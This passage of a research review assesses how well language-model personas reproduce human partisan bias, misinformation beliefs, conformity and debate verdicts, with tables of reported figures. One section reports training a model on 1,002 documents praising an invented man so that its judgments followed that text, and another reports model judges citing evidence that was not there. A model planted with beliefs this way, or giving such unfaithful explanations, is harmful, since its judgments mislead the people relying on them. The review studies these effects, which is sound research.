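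The study copies a 2019 experiment in which 1,120 Democrats and Republicans estimated figures such as the share of federal spending that goes to the military. Participants could revise each estimate twice, each time after seeing the average estimate of others in their own party. On five of the eight questions, one party typically gave higher estimates than the other. Both parties became more accurate, even though neither saw the other's estimates.

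In the simulation, each party had 35 personas, and each persona saw the average estimate of four fellow partisans. The simple persona was "a typical Democrat" or "a typical Republican" in the USA. GPT-4 wrote the detailed ones, such as a retired teacher from Portland who had campaigned for public education and enjoyed birdwatching. Half of the simulations prompted the model to reason step by step before each estimate.

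The table gives both results as percentages of the true answer. A negative change in error means the group became more accurate. Partisan bias is the gap between the parties, and it is negative when it runs in the opposite direction from the human gap.

| Group | Change in error | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −33.2 | 33.4 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed persona | −7.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5, detailed persona, step by step | −1.1 | 3.4 |
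| GPT-3.5, simple persona | −3.1 | −24.9 |
| GPT-3.5, simple persona, step by step | −2.1 | −22.2 |
| Vicuna, detailed persona | −0.7 | 4.4 |
| Vicuna, detailed persona, step by step | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Vicuna, simple persona | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Vicuna, simple persona, step by step | 0.6 | 3.9 |

The paper's abstract describes the bias and the gain in accuracy as human-like. In the best case, GPT-3.5 with detailed personas, both are in the same direction as in people, but the bias is about a sixth as large and the gain in accuracy less than a quarter as large. With simple personas, GPT-3.5 had a large bias in the opposite direction, so a researcher who used only party labels would have got the difference between the parties backwards.

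Step-by-step reasoning cut the improvement in GPT-3.5's detailed personas from 7.6 points to 1.1. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model's written reasoning followed the persona more than the facts. That would fit the account of motivated reasoning in *A Theory of Appropriateness*. It holds that a person's identity steers their reasoning rather than cutting it short, so more reasoning needn't bring them closer to the truth. Step-by-step reasoning had a less consistent effect on partisan bias, lowering it slightly in GPT-3.5's detailed personas and raising it slightly in Vicuna's.

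A group doesn't become more accurate just because its members listen to each other. Suppose that everyone moves the same share *a* of the way from their own estimate *x* to their neighbours' average *m*. Each new estimate is then

(1 − *a*) × *x* + *a* × *m*

Everyone in the simulation has four neighbours, so every estimate counts equally in the neighbours' averages, and averaging alone doesn't change the group's average. The group's average moves towards the truth only if members who start out more accurate revise their estimates less than the others do. The human groups improved this way, and the simulated groups also improved only on questions where the more accurate personas revised less.

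Training on human answers brought the models' error reduction and partisan bias much closer to those of people. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on Democrats' answers to four of the questions and another on Republicans', then tested both on the other four without any persona. Error fell by 14.1 points, compared with 12.2 among people, and partisan bias was 17.9, compared with 17.7. These figures exclude the 30% of the models' answers that the researchers discarded as unrealistic, including many negative unemployment rates. The models seem to have learned to give negative answers from a training question about the change in unemployment, where such answers make sense.

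### Newer models conform more than people do

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against individual people. They used data from 341 participants who had rated political statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). The participants then saw other people's ratings and reasons and could change their own. Each participant did three rounds, which gave 1,023 cases. Each of twelve open models played every participant, with that person's demographics and personality scores as the persona.

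Even the models' first ratings matched the human ratings poorly. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and those of the people it imitated was 0.31, for Llama 3.3 70B. The models' ratings were also distributed differently from the human ratings, with Wasserstein distances of 0.28 to 1.40, compared with 0.06 between two random halves of the human sample.

Models that reason before answering mostly disagreed with the statements more than people did, with an average rating of 1.45 compared with 2.25 for people. Two-thirds of the statements were false, so Proma and colleagues suggest that these models may have been better at spotting falsehoods. If so, this is another case where a model's accuracy made it a worse stand-in for people.

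To measure social influence, the researchers calculated how far each person's first rating was from the average of the ratings they saw, and correlated that distance with how much the person then changed their rating. The correlation was 0.32 among people. It was higher in 11 of the 12 models, reaching up to 0.55, and significantly higher in 8. The other model, Qwen3 4B, showed almost no correlation. The models were also bad at predicting how much a particular person would change their rating.

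The prompt may have encouraged some of this conformity by instructing the model to consider both its persona and its neighbours' opinions, whereas the participants saw the other ratings and had the option to update their own. The models also started from their own first ratings, not the participants'. This matters because Pohl and colleagues found that models predict people's later opinions much better when given the earlier ones.

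Large models rarely gave up an assigned false belief in a debate, but the prompt stated that belief outright and one debater defended it. Here, the model had to infer its opinion from a list of traits and then saw several real people's opinions. A persona judge's openness to other people's views may depend more on how firmly the prompt states its beliefs than on the kind of person it plays.

### Why the results seem to conflict

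Dash and colleagues conclude that political personas produce a recognisable bias, while Pate and colleagues conclude that models don't reproduce human motivated reasoning. They can both be right, because the two conclusions require different degrees of resemblance to people. The least demanding test is whether the bias favours the same side as it would in people. A stricter test is whether it is also as large. Researchers can then check whether the bias appears only in the same situations as in people, and whether instructions to be accurate reduce it by as much.

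| Study | Direction | Size | Conditions | Accuracy instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antelmi and colleagues | Partisan personas differ, but no human data | No human data | No human data | Not tested |
| Yeste and colleagues | Matches surveys overall | Scales not comparable | Order on the right mostly wrong since 2025 | Not tested |
| Chuang and colleagues (2023) | Right with detailed personas | About a sixth of the human bias at best | Not tested | Not tested |
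| Pate and colleagues, no persona | Often wrong | Not scored | No strong match | Included, but not scored separately |
| Pate and colleagues, demographics | Not scored | Not scored | No significant match | Included, but not scored separately |
| Proma and colleagues | Right for conformity in 11 of 12 models | Usually too strong | Not tested | Not tested |

A model can easily get the direction of partisan bias right, because its training data contains a great deal about what Democrats and Republicans think. Researchers can learn little from this about how strongly real partisans would lean.

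The partisan crowds showed too little bias, while simulated participants in other studies reacted too strongly. Pohl and colleagues cite replications of psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced the main effects but made them larger than they were in people. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini played 176 Republicans, each matched to a human participant by age, gender, race, trust in the media and other traits. It overestimated how well a procedure for removing bias from the news would work. Because the errors go in both directions, no single correction factor will turn a simulated bias into a human one.

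The conditions under which people show bias are harder to reproduce, because a model must also be unbiased when people are. In the 2013 experiment, people followed their party only when the parties were sharply divided. A persona that always followed its party would match people in the divided condition, and a researcher who ran only that condition would count it as a success.

Models can also show biases that people lack. Pohl and colleagues looked for traits that predicted how much someone's opinion changed in their study of Reddit comments. Agreeableness predicted opinion change in Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B, and ethnicity and education predicted it in GPT-5.2. None of these traits had a noticeable effect among the human participants. The researchers screened many traits, so a few of these links may be due to chance. But a longer persona gives a model more traits to react to, whether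 or not they matter to real people.

The perspective a prompt asks for also affects how easily a model is persuaded. Chen and colleagues had their eight models either play a Reddit poster or predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight were harder to persuade as observers, even with the same posts and replies.

Accuracy instructions matter most for the debate experiments, but people don't always respond to them. In the energy-law experiment, people's opinions didn't change when they expected to have to justify them. In the fracking and nanotubes experiment, an accuracy prompt with a correction helped restore support after politicised doubt. A faithful persona would respond only in the second case.

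Rahman and colleagues gave every persona judge in the COVID-19 debates such an instruction. If models follow it more readily than people do, a persona that is clearly partisan in a survey could lose most of its bias when it judges a debate.

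## How well do simulated people predict which claims real people believe?

Simulated people predict what real people believe better than chance, but only slightly when the model knows just someone's demographics and a few attitudes. In three surveys about misinformation, the correlation between real and simulated answers was between 0.02 and 0.32. Predictions improve a lot when the model is given a long interview with the person and their answers to many other questions, at least for general survey questions. None of these studies includes a debate, but most cover far more people than the debate experiments do. Some also measure how consistently people give the same answers when asked again, which affects how good a prediction score looks.

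### Three ways to match people

Suppose 100 people rate a false claim and a model rates it under 100 personas, one for each person. Researchers can ask three questions about how closely the two sets of ratings match, and a poor simulation can do well on any one of them.

| Question | Measure | A poor simulation that does well |
|---|---|---|
| Does the group have the right average and spread? | Wasserstein distance | Gives people's real answers to the wrong personas |
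| Do the right traits predict belief? | Correlations and regressions | Adds one point to every real answer |
| Is each individual right? | Share of exact matches, or correlation across people | Gives everyone the most common answer |

Shuffling the real answers among the 100 people keeps the Wasserstein distance at zero, but traits such as trust in science no longer predict who believes the claim, and the answers match individuals only as often as chance would. Adding one point to every real answer preserves every correlation but makes the average and all 100 answers wrong. If 80 of the 100 people reject the claim, a model that always rejects it matches 80% of them, even though its answers never vary.

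The two individual measures, average error and correlation, can also disagree. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that answers 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is a model that answers 3 and 5. But only the second model's answers show which person feels less in control, and they correlate perfectly with the real answers.

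*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that simulated Europeans could reproduce the ranking of countries by average attitude, mainly because the prompt named the country, but did not support predictions about individuals. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other comparing gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He tried 252 combinations of model, settings, demographic detail and way of asking the questions. The real correlation between the scales was 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Setups that ranked people better on the just-world scale also tended to get the spread of its scores right, but they were somewhat worse at reproducing the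 correlation between the two scales. With one GPT-3.5 setup, raising the randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the simulated correlation from 0.24 to −0.18.

A simulated group can match the average answer to every question even if its members don't resemble real individuals. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared whole questionnaires of 100 answers. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one. They then took the distance that 95% of real respondents fell within and divided it by the same distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated group covers real people as well as another human sample would.

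Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 (lower is better) on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, religious and political values, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an American election survey. A simple program did better, at 1.16 and 1.25, even though it drew each answer independently of the respondent's other answers. It had an advantage because it drew from the real group's distribution of answers to each question. Once the researchers corrected the models' answers to match those distributions, the models did better than the program. But they still did not cover everyone in the real group, so a panel of persona judges may lack some combinations of beliefs that real panels contain.

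### Believing and sharing misinformation

Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, asked all three questions about belief in misinformation. They used surveys of 486 Americans on health, 377 Americans on climate change and 708 South Koreans on pandemic politics. Participants said whether they believed each of three to five claims and whether they would share it. One health claim was that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and one climate claim was that a single eruption of Mount Etna releases more carbon dioxide than all human activity. Participants also described the people they talk to, information that most simulation studies leave out.

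The researchers gave the model a participant's profile in three blocks: personal network, demographics, then attitudes and behaviour such as trust in science and social media use. They told it to answer from the profile alone and to make its best estimate if the profile lacked information. They used separate prompts for belief and sharing. They ran GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 4.1 Fast and Olmo 3.1, some of them both with and without reasoning, for 13 setups in total. They also tried putting the network block last and replacing individual answers with summary scores, but no model or format was consistently best.

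The match between the simulated and real distributions depended heavily on the model. On a scale from 0 (believing none of the climate claims) to 1 (believing all of them), the Wasserstein distance from people was 0.056 for the closest setups and 0.435 for Olmo when it answered without reasoning first. Setups that matched the distribution closely also did not necessarily predict individuals' answers well. For sharing in the Korean survey, Grok without reasoning had the smallest distance of any setup with the original prompt, 0.021, but the correlation between its answers and those of the people it imitated was 0.016.

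The table shows results for the original prompt, with answers averaged across all 13 setups. The middle columns give the share of variation in the answers that a regression on the profile explains, tested on people not used to fit it.

| Survey and question | Explained in people | Explained in simulation | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, belief | 6.9% | 83.1% | 0.24 |
| Health, sharing | 19.1% | 86.2% | 0.28 |
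| Climate, belief | 10.2% | 75.9% | 0.29 |
| Climate, sharing | 20.5% | 75.2% | 0.15 |
| Korean politics, belief | 22.8% | 74.0% | 0.32 |
| Korean politics, sharing | 4.2% | 58.0% | 0.02 |

Simulated people were far more predictable than real ones. They also hardly distinguished believing a claim from being willing to share it. The correlation between the two was 0.93 among simulated people and 0.61 among real people in the health survey, 0.96 and 0.42 in the climate survey, and 0.75 and 0.34 in the Korean survey.

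Averaging the setups probably exaggerates this contrast, because it removes noise from the simulated answers and leaves it in the human ones. If the profile explains a share *s* of the variation in one setup's answers, and the rest is noise that differs between setups, the explained share after averaging *n* setups is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *n*)

With 13 setups, a share of 27% would become 83%, and 27% is still about four times the human figure for belief in the health claims. But for the Korean political claims, a share of 18% would be enough to produce the reported 74%, and 18% is below the 22.8% found in people. Different models probably make many of the same errors, so their noise is unlikely to be as independent as this extreme case assumes, and the true inflation is probably larger. Fitting the regression to each setup separately would show how much larger.

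Noise is less likely to explain the difference in which traits mattered. Attitudes and personal networks both helped predict what real people believed and shared, but in the simulated answers, attitudes and behaviour accounted for nearly all the predictive power, and removing the network information made almost no difference. The models put too much weight on trust in science, political leaning and social media use in particular. A later section discusses why attitudes get so much weight.

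A persona judge built mainly from attitudes may therefore follow its description too closely, as models assigned a belief did in the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues.

### Guessing a group's beliefs from a survey

Attitudes are useful to a model, but researchers don't always have them. Borah, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *BELIEFSIM*, tried to fill them in from demographics:

1. They sorted 126 questions from the World Values Survey into seven kinds of belief, including trust in sources of knowledge, moral values and a tendency to see conspiracies.
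2. For a demographic group, such as people aged 60 or over, they looked up the most common answer to each question.
3. They put those answers in the prompt as the persona's past beliefs, and told the model to stay consistent with them where reasonable.
4. The model then judged a claim true or false, and the researchers checked its answer against a real participant's.

The participants came from two earlier studies. In PANDORA, 318 people each judged three rumours from news events. In MIST, a test of susceptibility to misinformation, 409 people all judged the same 100 claims.

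Averaged over seven models, accuracy on PANDORA rose from 56.8% with no persona to 65.6% with demographics and survey beliefs. On MIST it rose from 88.9% to 90.9%. Both gains are for whichever of the seven kinds of belief scored highest on the same answers being predicted, so they overstate what a researcher could expect with new people. Demographics alone did slightly worse than no persona on both datasets. The gains are much smaller in the paper's breakdown by model, which is not labelled as showing the best kind of belief. There, the seven models averaged 55.3% on PANDORA with demographics alone and 57.1% with survey beliefs added. Six improved by at most 4 points, and one got worse.

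The survey beliefs also add no information about an individual, because they follow entirely from the demographic group. The researchers used one trait at a time, so in the age comparison every participant aged 60 or over had the same persona. At best, such a prompt produces the group's majority answer, so it gets some people wrong whenever people of the same age disagree. Consistent with this, accuracy on PANDORA was 58.2% on the claims that participants agreed about most and 42.9% on those they agreed about least.

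Information about the individual seemed to help less than the group's survey beliefs. Accuracy was usually lower when the prompt instead contained two of the participant's own judgments of other claims. On PANDORA, however, the average was lower only because of one model, DeepSeek 7B, which fell to 41%. The other six models did slightly better on average with the participant's own judgments. Two judgments on arbitrary topics are also a weak test, since Chuang and colleagues found that a belief improves prediction mainly when it relates to the question.

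For training, the researchers first used the survey to teach a small added component to predict the distribution of each group's answers, so it learned how much a group's members disagreed as well as their most common answer. They then froze that component and trained a classifier to combine it with the claim. On a further MIST study, Qwen2.5-14B reached 92.4%, compared with 72.0% after ordinary training on participants' judgments. Models trained in two stages did much better on this study with or without this particular component, so it probably contributed little of the gain.

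The absolute scores call for some caution because Qwen matched 96% of the MIST judgments with no persona and no training, but after two-stage training it matched only 79% in a set that came mostly from MIST. The two tests may have used different selections of judgments, but a trained model should not normally score 17 points lower than an untrained one. High MIST scores may also come largely from models and people both being right, as with agreement in the COVID-19 debates.

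### Learning from one person's past judgments

A more direct approach is to show the model how a particular person has judged before. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 32 trained annotators who compared pairs of chatbot replies. Annotators chose the more helpful reply in one task and the less harmful reply in the other, or answered "neutral". Each task had 21 annotators, who each made 100 judgments.

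These tasks aren't mainly political, and the study didn't record the annotators' beliefs about a contested claim beforehand. It is therefore only indirect evidence about sceptics or partisans, but it is a closer test of how well simulations match individual people than the misinformation studies are.

The researchers recorded each annotator's judgments, along with what they clicked on, how long they looked at it and what they went back to. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their reasoning aloud. The researchers set aside 40 of each annotator's judgments as possible examples and used the other 60 as the test. In the prompt, they showed the model between one and eight examples, then asked first whether the annotator would have a preference between a new pair of replies and, if so, which reply they would prefer.

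| What the examples contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (plain judge) | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and interface logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

These figures are averages across four models and every nonzero number of examples. Including people's reasons improved accuracy, but including interface logs lowered it on balance. A reason shows what the person cared about, whereas a long pause over a paragraph could mean interest, confusion or an interruption. The reasons took annotators about five times as long to provide as the logs. Accuracy stopped improving after about four examples.

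The best recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and reasons, reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. These scores were 9.9 and 5.8 points higher than the same model's scores as a plain judge. The researchers chose this setup from 64 combinations after seeing the results, so the gain would probably be smaller with a new group of annotators.

Some of the improvement comes from using the annotator's own examples. When the prompt contained another annotator's examples instead, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But averaged over all setups, the simulation was not significantly more accurate than always predicting each annotator's most frequent answer.

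He and colleagues also looked at the roughly one in five judgments where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The simulation got 37% of these right on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. They stress that always predicting the majority answer would get none right. However, choosing among the three answers at random would get 33%, so the model was only slightly better than guessing at predicting these disagreements. Random guessing would do much worse on the judgments where the annotator agreed with the majority.

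Accuracy in predicting helpfulness judgments ranged from 39% to 66% across annotators. People who often answered "neutral" were harder to predict, with a correlation between neutral answers and accuracy of −0.89 on helpfulness but only −0.27 on harmlessness. People who often disagreed with the other annotators were also harder to predict. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who often chose "neutral" in one tended to do so in the other, but those who were easy to predict in one did not tend to be easy to predict in the other.

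This is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate dissenters, but the method would suit debate experiments. Each COVID-19 judge took part in about nine debates, so researchers could include four of those debates and the judge's written reasons in the prompt, then test the model on the rest.

### How consistent are people with themselves?

A score of 58% might be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how often the annotators would repeat their own judgments. He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask the annotators to judge anything twice. Other studies have asked people the same questions again and used their consistency as an upper limit for prediction accuracy.

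Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, using an AI interviewer. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. They chose the same answer 79.5% of the time. In the version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5, the model predicted their original answers to 150 questions. The third column divides its accuracy by the ceiling. The last column shows how far it got from the most common answer to the ceiling:

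(accuracy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Model with demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Model with interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Model with interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
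| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best simulation scores 92% after dividing by the ceiling, but giving everyone the same answer already scores 75%, and demographics add almost nothing. The last column is more informative. It shows that a long interview and a person's other answers closed two-thirds of the gap between that 75% and the ceiling, which is still a real achievement. Some of this is closer to reading an answer than predicting it, because the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten, even after the researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

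The simulation with both sources was 5.2 points more accurate for the best-predicted ideological group than for the worst. People's own consistency, the ceiling on accuracy, also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the accuracy gap may not reflect bias in the model.

A similar project has had more mixed results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of over 2,000 Americans, which researchers use to build "digital twins" of them. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% of the ceiling. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that 100% of the ceiling usually means that a twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

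Peng and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins'. They scored accuracy by closeness, so answering 6 when the person said 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 83% accurate. The twins averaged 74.8%, the same model with only demographics 74.6%, the model with no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. The correlation was lower on political questions, and accuracy tended to be higher for people with moderate political views, so people with strong opinions may be among the hardest to copy.

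The two projects used different models and measures, but the type of question may matter more. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes. In their economic games, where participants made choices for real money, interviews and survey answers predicted those choices no better than demographics did. A person's verdict after a debate depends on both their existing attitudes and how they handle new arguments, so results from attitude surveys probably overstate how well a detailed persona would predict that verdict.

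A model's accuracy can exceed people's self-consistency. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time, and their answers on different occasions are independent. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time, so its accuracy divided by their self-consistency will be 110%. Memory can lower this relative score, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it and seem more consistent than they are.

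Researchers can correct a correlation for inconsistent answers by dividing it by the square root of the product of the people's and the simulation's reliabilities. Reliability here is the correlation between repeated answers to the same questions. On the survey questions with ordered answers, people's reliability was 0.76, and the correction raised the best simulation's correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. If answers about misinformation were equally reliable, the highest correlation in the table from Choi and colleagues would rise only from 0.32 to 0.36, so human inconsistency can't explain most of the shortfall there.

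There is no measure of how consistently participants in the COVID-19 debates would repeat their own verdicts, so it's unclear how much of the one-third disagreement between persona judges and people comes from model error. Researchers could estimate that consistency by having participants judge the same transcript again some weeks later, though some would remember their first verdict.

Even a model that reached the accuracy ceiling might not be able to replace people. When people change their answers, the changes may largely cancel out in a large group, but if a model's errors are all in the same direction, adding more simulated people only makes the wrong average more precise.

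## Does the model's own view show through the persona?

The model's own view often shows through the persona, though how strongly depends on the prompt and the claim. In 2023, simulated people drifted towards accurate beliefs despite their assigned roles, and model judges without a persona still score an argument higher when it fits what they learned in training. Newer models can maintain a false belief that contradicts what they know if the prompt states it firmly. This may partly explain why personas made judges more accurate in one debate study and much less accurate in the other.

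### Two sources for one verdict

Someone who doubts a fact usually hasn't seen the evidence for it or doesn't trust it, whereas a model told to doubt the same fact probably had it many times in its training data. Developers also train models to answer accurately and correct falsehoods, so playing a mistaken person goes against that training.

One question from Carro and colleagues concerns the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment near Oxford. The true statement is that it produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained a fusion reaction. Suppose that the prompt gives the judge the belief that nobody has achieved controlled fusion on Earth. The judge then goes through four steps:

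1. It reads the belief. The prompt adds a belief but removes nothing, so the model still has whatever it learned about the experiment.
2. It gives a first verdict. The belief points to the false statement and the model's knowledge to the true one. The question asks only which statement the judge thinks is correct.
3. It reads the debate, in which one side cites the 59 megajoules. A person with this belief has to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar figure, but the model may recognise it.
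4. It gives a final verdict, with instructions to use only the belief and the arguments. If it now picks the true statement, the argument may have persuaded it, or the argument may have seemed strong because the model already had the answer.

At the second step, the assigned belief usually determined the verdict, even for the large models, despite their better knowledge. The two Gemini models were the most accurate without an assigned belief and the least accurate with a false one. Being able to identify the right answer may even help a model play someone who gets it wrong, though five models are too few to establish that.

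### Early simulations drifted towards the truth

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal et al., 2023) tested whether language models could replace the equations used to simulate how opinions spread. Each group had ten GPT-3.5 agents, each with a persona that included a name, political leaning and occupation, plus a starting opinion about a theory. The theories covered 15 topics with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. A separate model scored the reaction from −2 (strongly negative about the theory) to +2 (strongly positive).

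Starting opinions were evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. The first row of the table shows the groups' final opinions when the agents received no further instructions. The other rows show their final opinions when the researchers prompted the agents for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs.

| Prompt | False theory: average | False theory: spread | True theory: average | True theory: spread |
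|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmation bias | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the bias prompt, the agents mostly came to reject false theories and, less firmly, to accept true ones, even though the prompt restricted them to information from within the simulation. In one run, all ten agents began strongly convinced that global warming is a hoax. They had only each other to talk to, yet their average opinion fell from +2 to −1.3. Opinions also tended to move towards the truth when the researchers asked each agent for its opinion ten times with no conversation, so the drift came largely from the model.

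The agents shifted less toward the truth when the claim was true than when it was false. When all ten began by strongly denying that global warming is real, their average rating rose only from −2 to −1.2. Chuang and colleagues speculate that training had taught the model to refute false statements more than to endorse true ones. A persona judge with the same tendency would seem more open to correction on false claims than on true ones, so debate studies should report results for true and false claims separately.

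The weak bias prompt told agents that they would be less likely to believe information that contradicted their beliefs, and the strong one told them to dismiss it completely. With true theories, the average opinion and the spread of opinions barely changed under the strong prompt. With false theories, opinions still moved clearly towards the truth, even under the strong prompt. Neither result closely matches how people behaved in the debate experiments, where about a third corrected a wrong answer. The simulation had no human data for judging how much bias would be realistic. The researchers concluded that prompting alone might not be enough, and suggested training models on real people's conversations.

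Newer models don't always drift this way. Carro and colleagues also ran seven experiments with panels of judges, mostly copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Each judge gave a verdict on the debate before any discussion. Reading the debate raised accuracy by 4 to 8 points among judges with a true belief and lowered it by 2 to 13 points among those with a false one. The prompt's wording may matter as much as the model. The 2023 prompt labelled the agent's opinion an "initial belief", which almost implies that it will change, while the newer prompt instructed judges to answer from their belief throughout.

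### Judges score an argument higher when they agree with it

In a debate, the model's view can also affect how good each side's arguments seem to it. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 15 models without personas, which shows what a persona would have to overcome. The models rated the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. A higher score for a claim the model believes might be deserved, because people can often make a better case for a true claim than for a false one.

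The simplest test avoids this by using single sentences with no evidence. The researchers asked for ratings of a claim and its negation. In their example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" scored 1, while the same sentence with "cannot" scored 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither sentence offers any argument.

For harmful claims, the average gap between negation and original ranged from 0.78 points in Qwen3-4B to 2.56 in Aya Expanse 8B. The largest gap in the study was 3.4 points on a scale with a range of 6. None of the four prompts eliminated the gap for harmful claims or misinformation, including one that told the model to judge rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. Such instructions widened the gap in 35% to 43% of conditions. Zahraei and colleagues also found that a bare assertion could outscore a well-made argument for the other side.

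The models' explanations are grounds for caution about relying on a judge's written reasons. In 88% of the explanations for bare assertions that scored 5 or more, the model wrote that evidence was missing but still justified the high score, for instance because the claim was generally accepted. In the other 12%, the model referred to studies or a scientific consensus as if the assertion had mentioned them.

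To check that models weren't simply giving true claims higher scores, the researchers invented a man called Soriel Anvik and trained a small open model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's score for the claim that he is smart rose from 1 to 6, one of the largest changes. On average, positive claims gained about 1.2 points and strong arguments against him lost about 1.1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. There is no truth about an invented man, so the scores must have followed whatever the training documents said. A judge of this kind would favour its own views whether or not they were true.

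Ordinary training seems to strengthen the effect. Tulu 3, another open model, has public versions from several stages of its training. On misinformation, the gap was 2.44 points after the model had learned from example answers. It rose to 3.29 after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was 3.14 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

Two further tests come closer to what a debate judge does. In one, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure on opposite sides of a claim. On claims about harmful stereotypes, the judges scored the true side higher by 0.36 to 2.22 points, depending on the model. Asking OLMo to explain its reasoning widened its gap between the two sides from 0.36 to 2.86 points. In the other, models received an authoritative document supporting a claim that contradicted their training. On misinformation claims, GPT-4o mini overrode the document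 39% of the time and Gemma 2 9B 90% of the time.

If persona judges share this bias, they will favour the true side on subjects the model knows about. They would then abandon false beliefs more often than the arguments justify, and researchers would mistakenly attribute those changes to the debate. Repeating the single-sentence test with personas would show the size of this effect. If a judge playing a vaccine sceptic still rates "vaccines do not cause autism" far above its negation, the model's own view is influencing the rating.

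A model's leanings can show through the persona, as well as its factual knowledge. When asked whether atheists or Jews are more moral, GPT-4o mini gave no answer, but it rated "Atheists are moral" 5 for persuasiveness and "Jews are moral" 2.

### Does reasoning help a model hold a political view?

Political questions often have no correct answer that could pull the model away from its persona, but the model's own leanings still can. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, tried to train such leanings away. They trained a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss election candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American survey respondents. The prompt named only the country, so the model had to learn the views from the person's or party's past answers. It first imitated written arguments that led to those answers, then wrote its own reasoning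 and was rewarded when its final answer matched the real one.

The researchers tested each copy on new questions. They used a score called macro-F1, which counts every answer option equally so that a model can't do well by always giving the most common answer. The results for Magistral 24B, the best of the three models overall, were as follows:

| Dataset | Random answers | Imitation only | Imitation, then rewards |
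|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss candidates | 50.0 | 67.6 | 70.7 |
| German parties | 33.3 | 51.9 | 53.2 |
| American respondents | 33.3 | 39.2 | 45.4 |

Adding rewards helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, by 1.4 to 6.5 points. But the imitation-only models also learned to write out reasons, so the comparison shows that practice at reasoning towards a person's answers helps, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Without such practice, reasoning may hurt, since Zahraei and colleagues found that asking for explicit reasons increased the models' own bias in 40% of conditions.

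In one published example, a model gave the right answer for reasons that didn't quite fit the persona. Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether it is really a big problem if some people have more of a chance in life than others, and it originally answered that it is. After training on a right-wing American's answers, it gave that person's answer, that it isn't, but its reasoning still included the view that everyone should have access to basic necessities and opportunities. An opponent in a debate could appeal to that view.

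Llama was generally better at copying people on the left. To test whether its own leaning was responsible, Berdoz and colleagues reversed every Swiss candidate's answers, which roughly turns a right-wing candidate into a left-wing one, and trained new copies. If Llama's leaning were the whole explanation, the reversed right-wing candidates should have become about as easy to copy as the real left-wing ones. They became easier to copy, but not as easy as the real left-wing ones, so the leaning probably explains only part of the difference.

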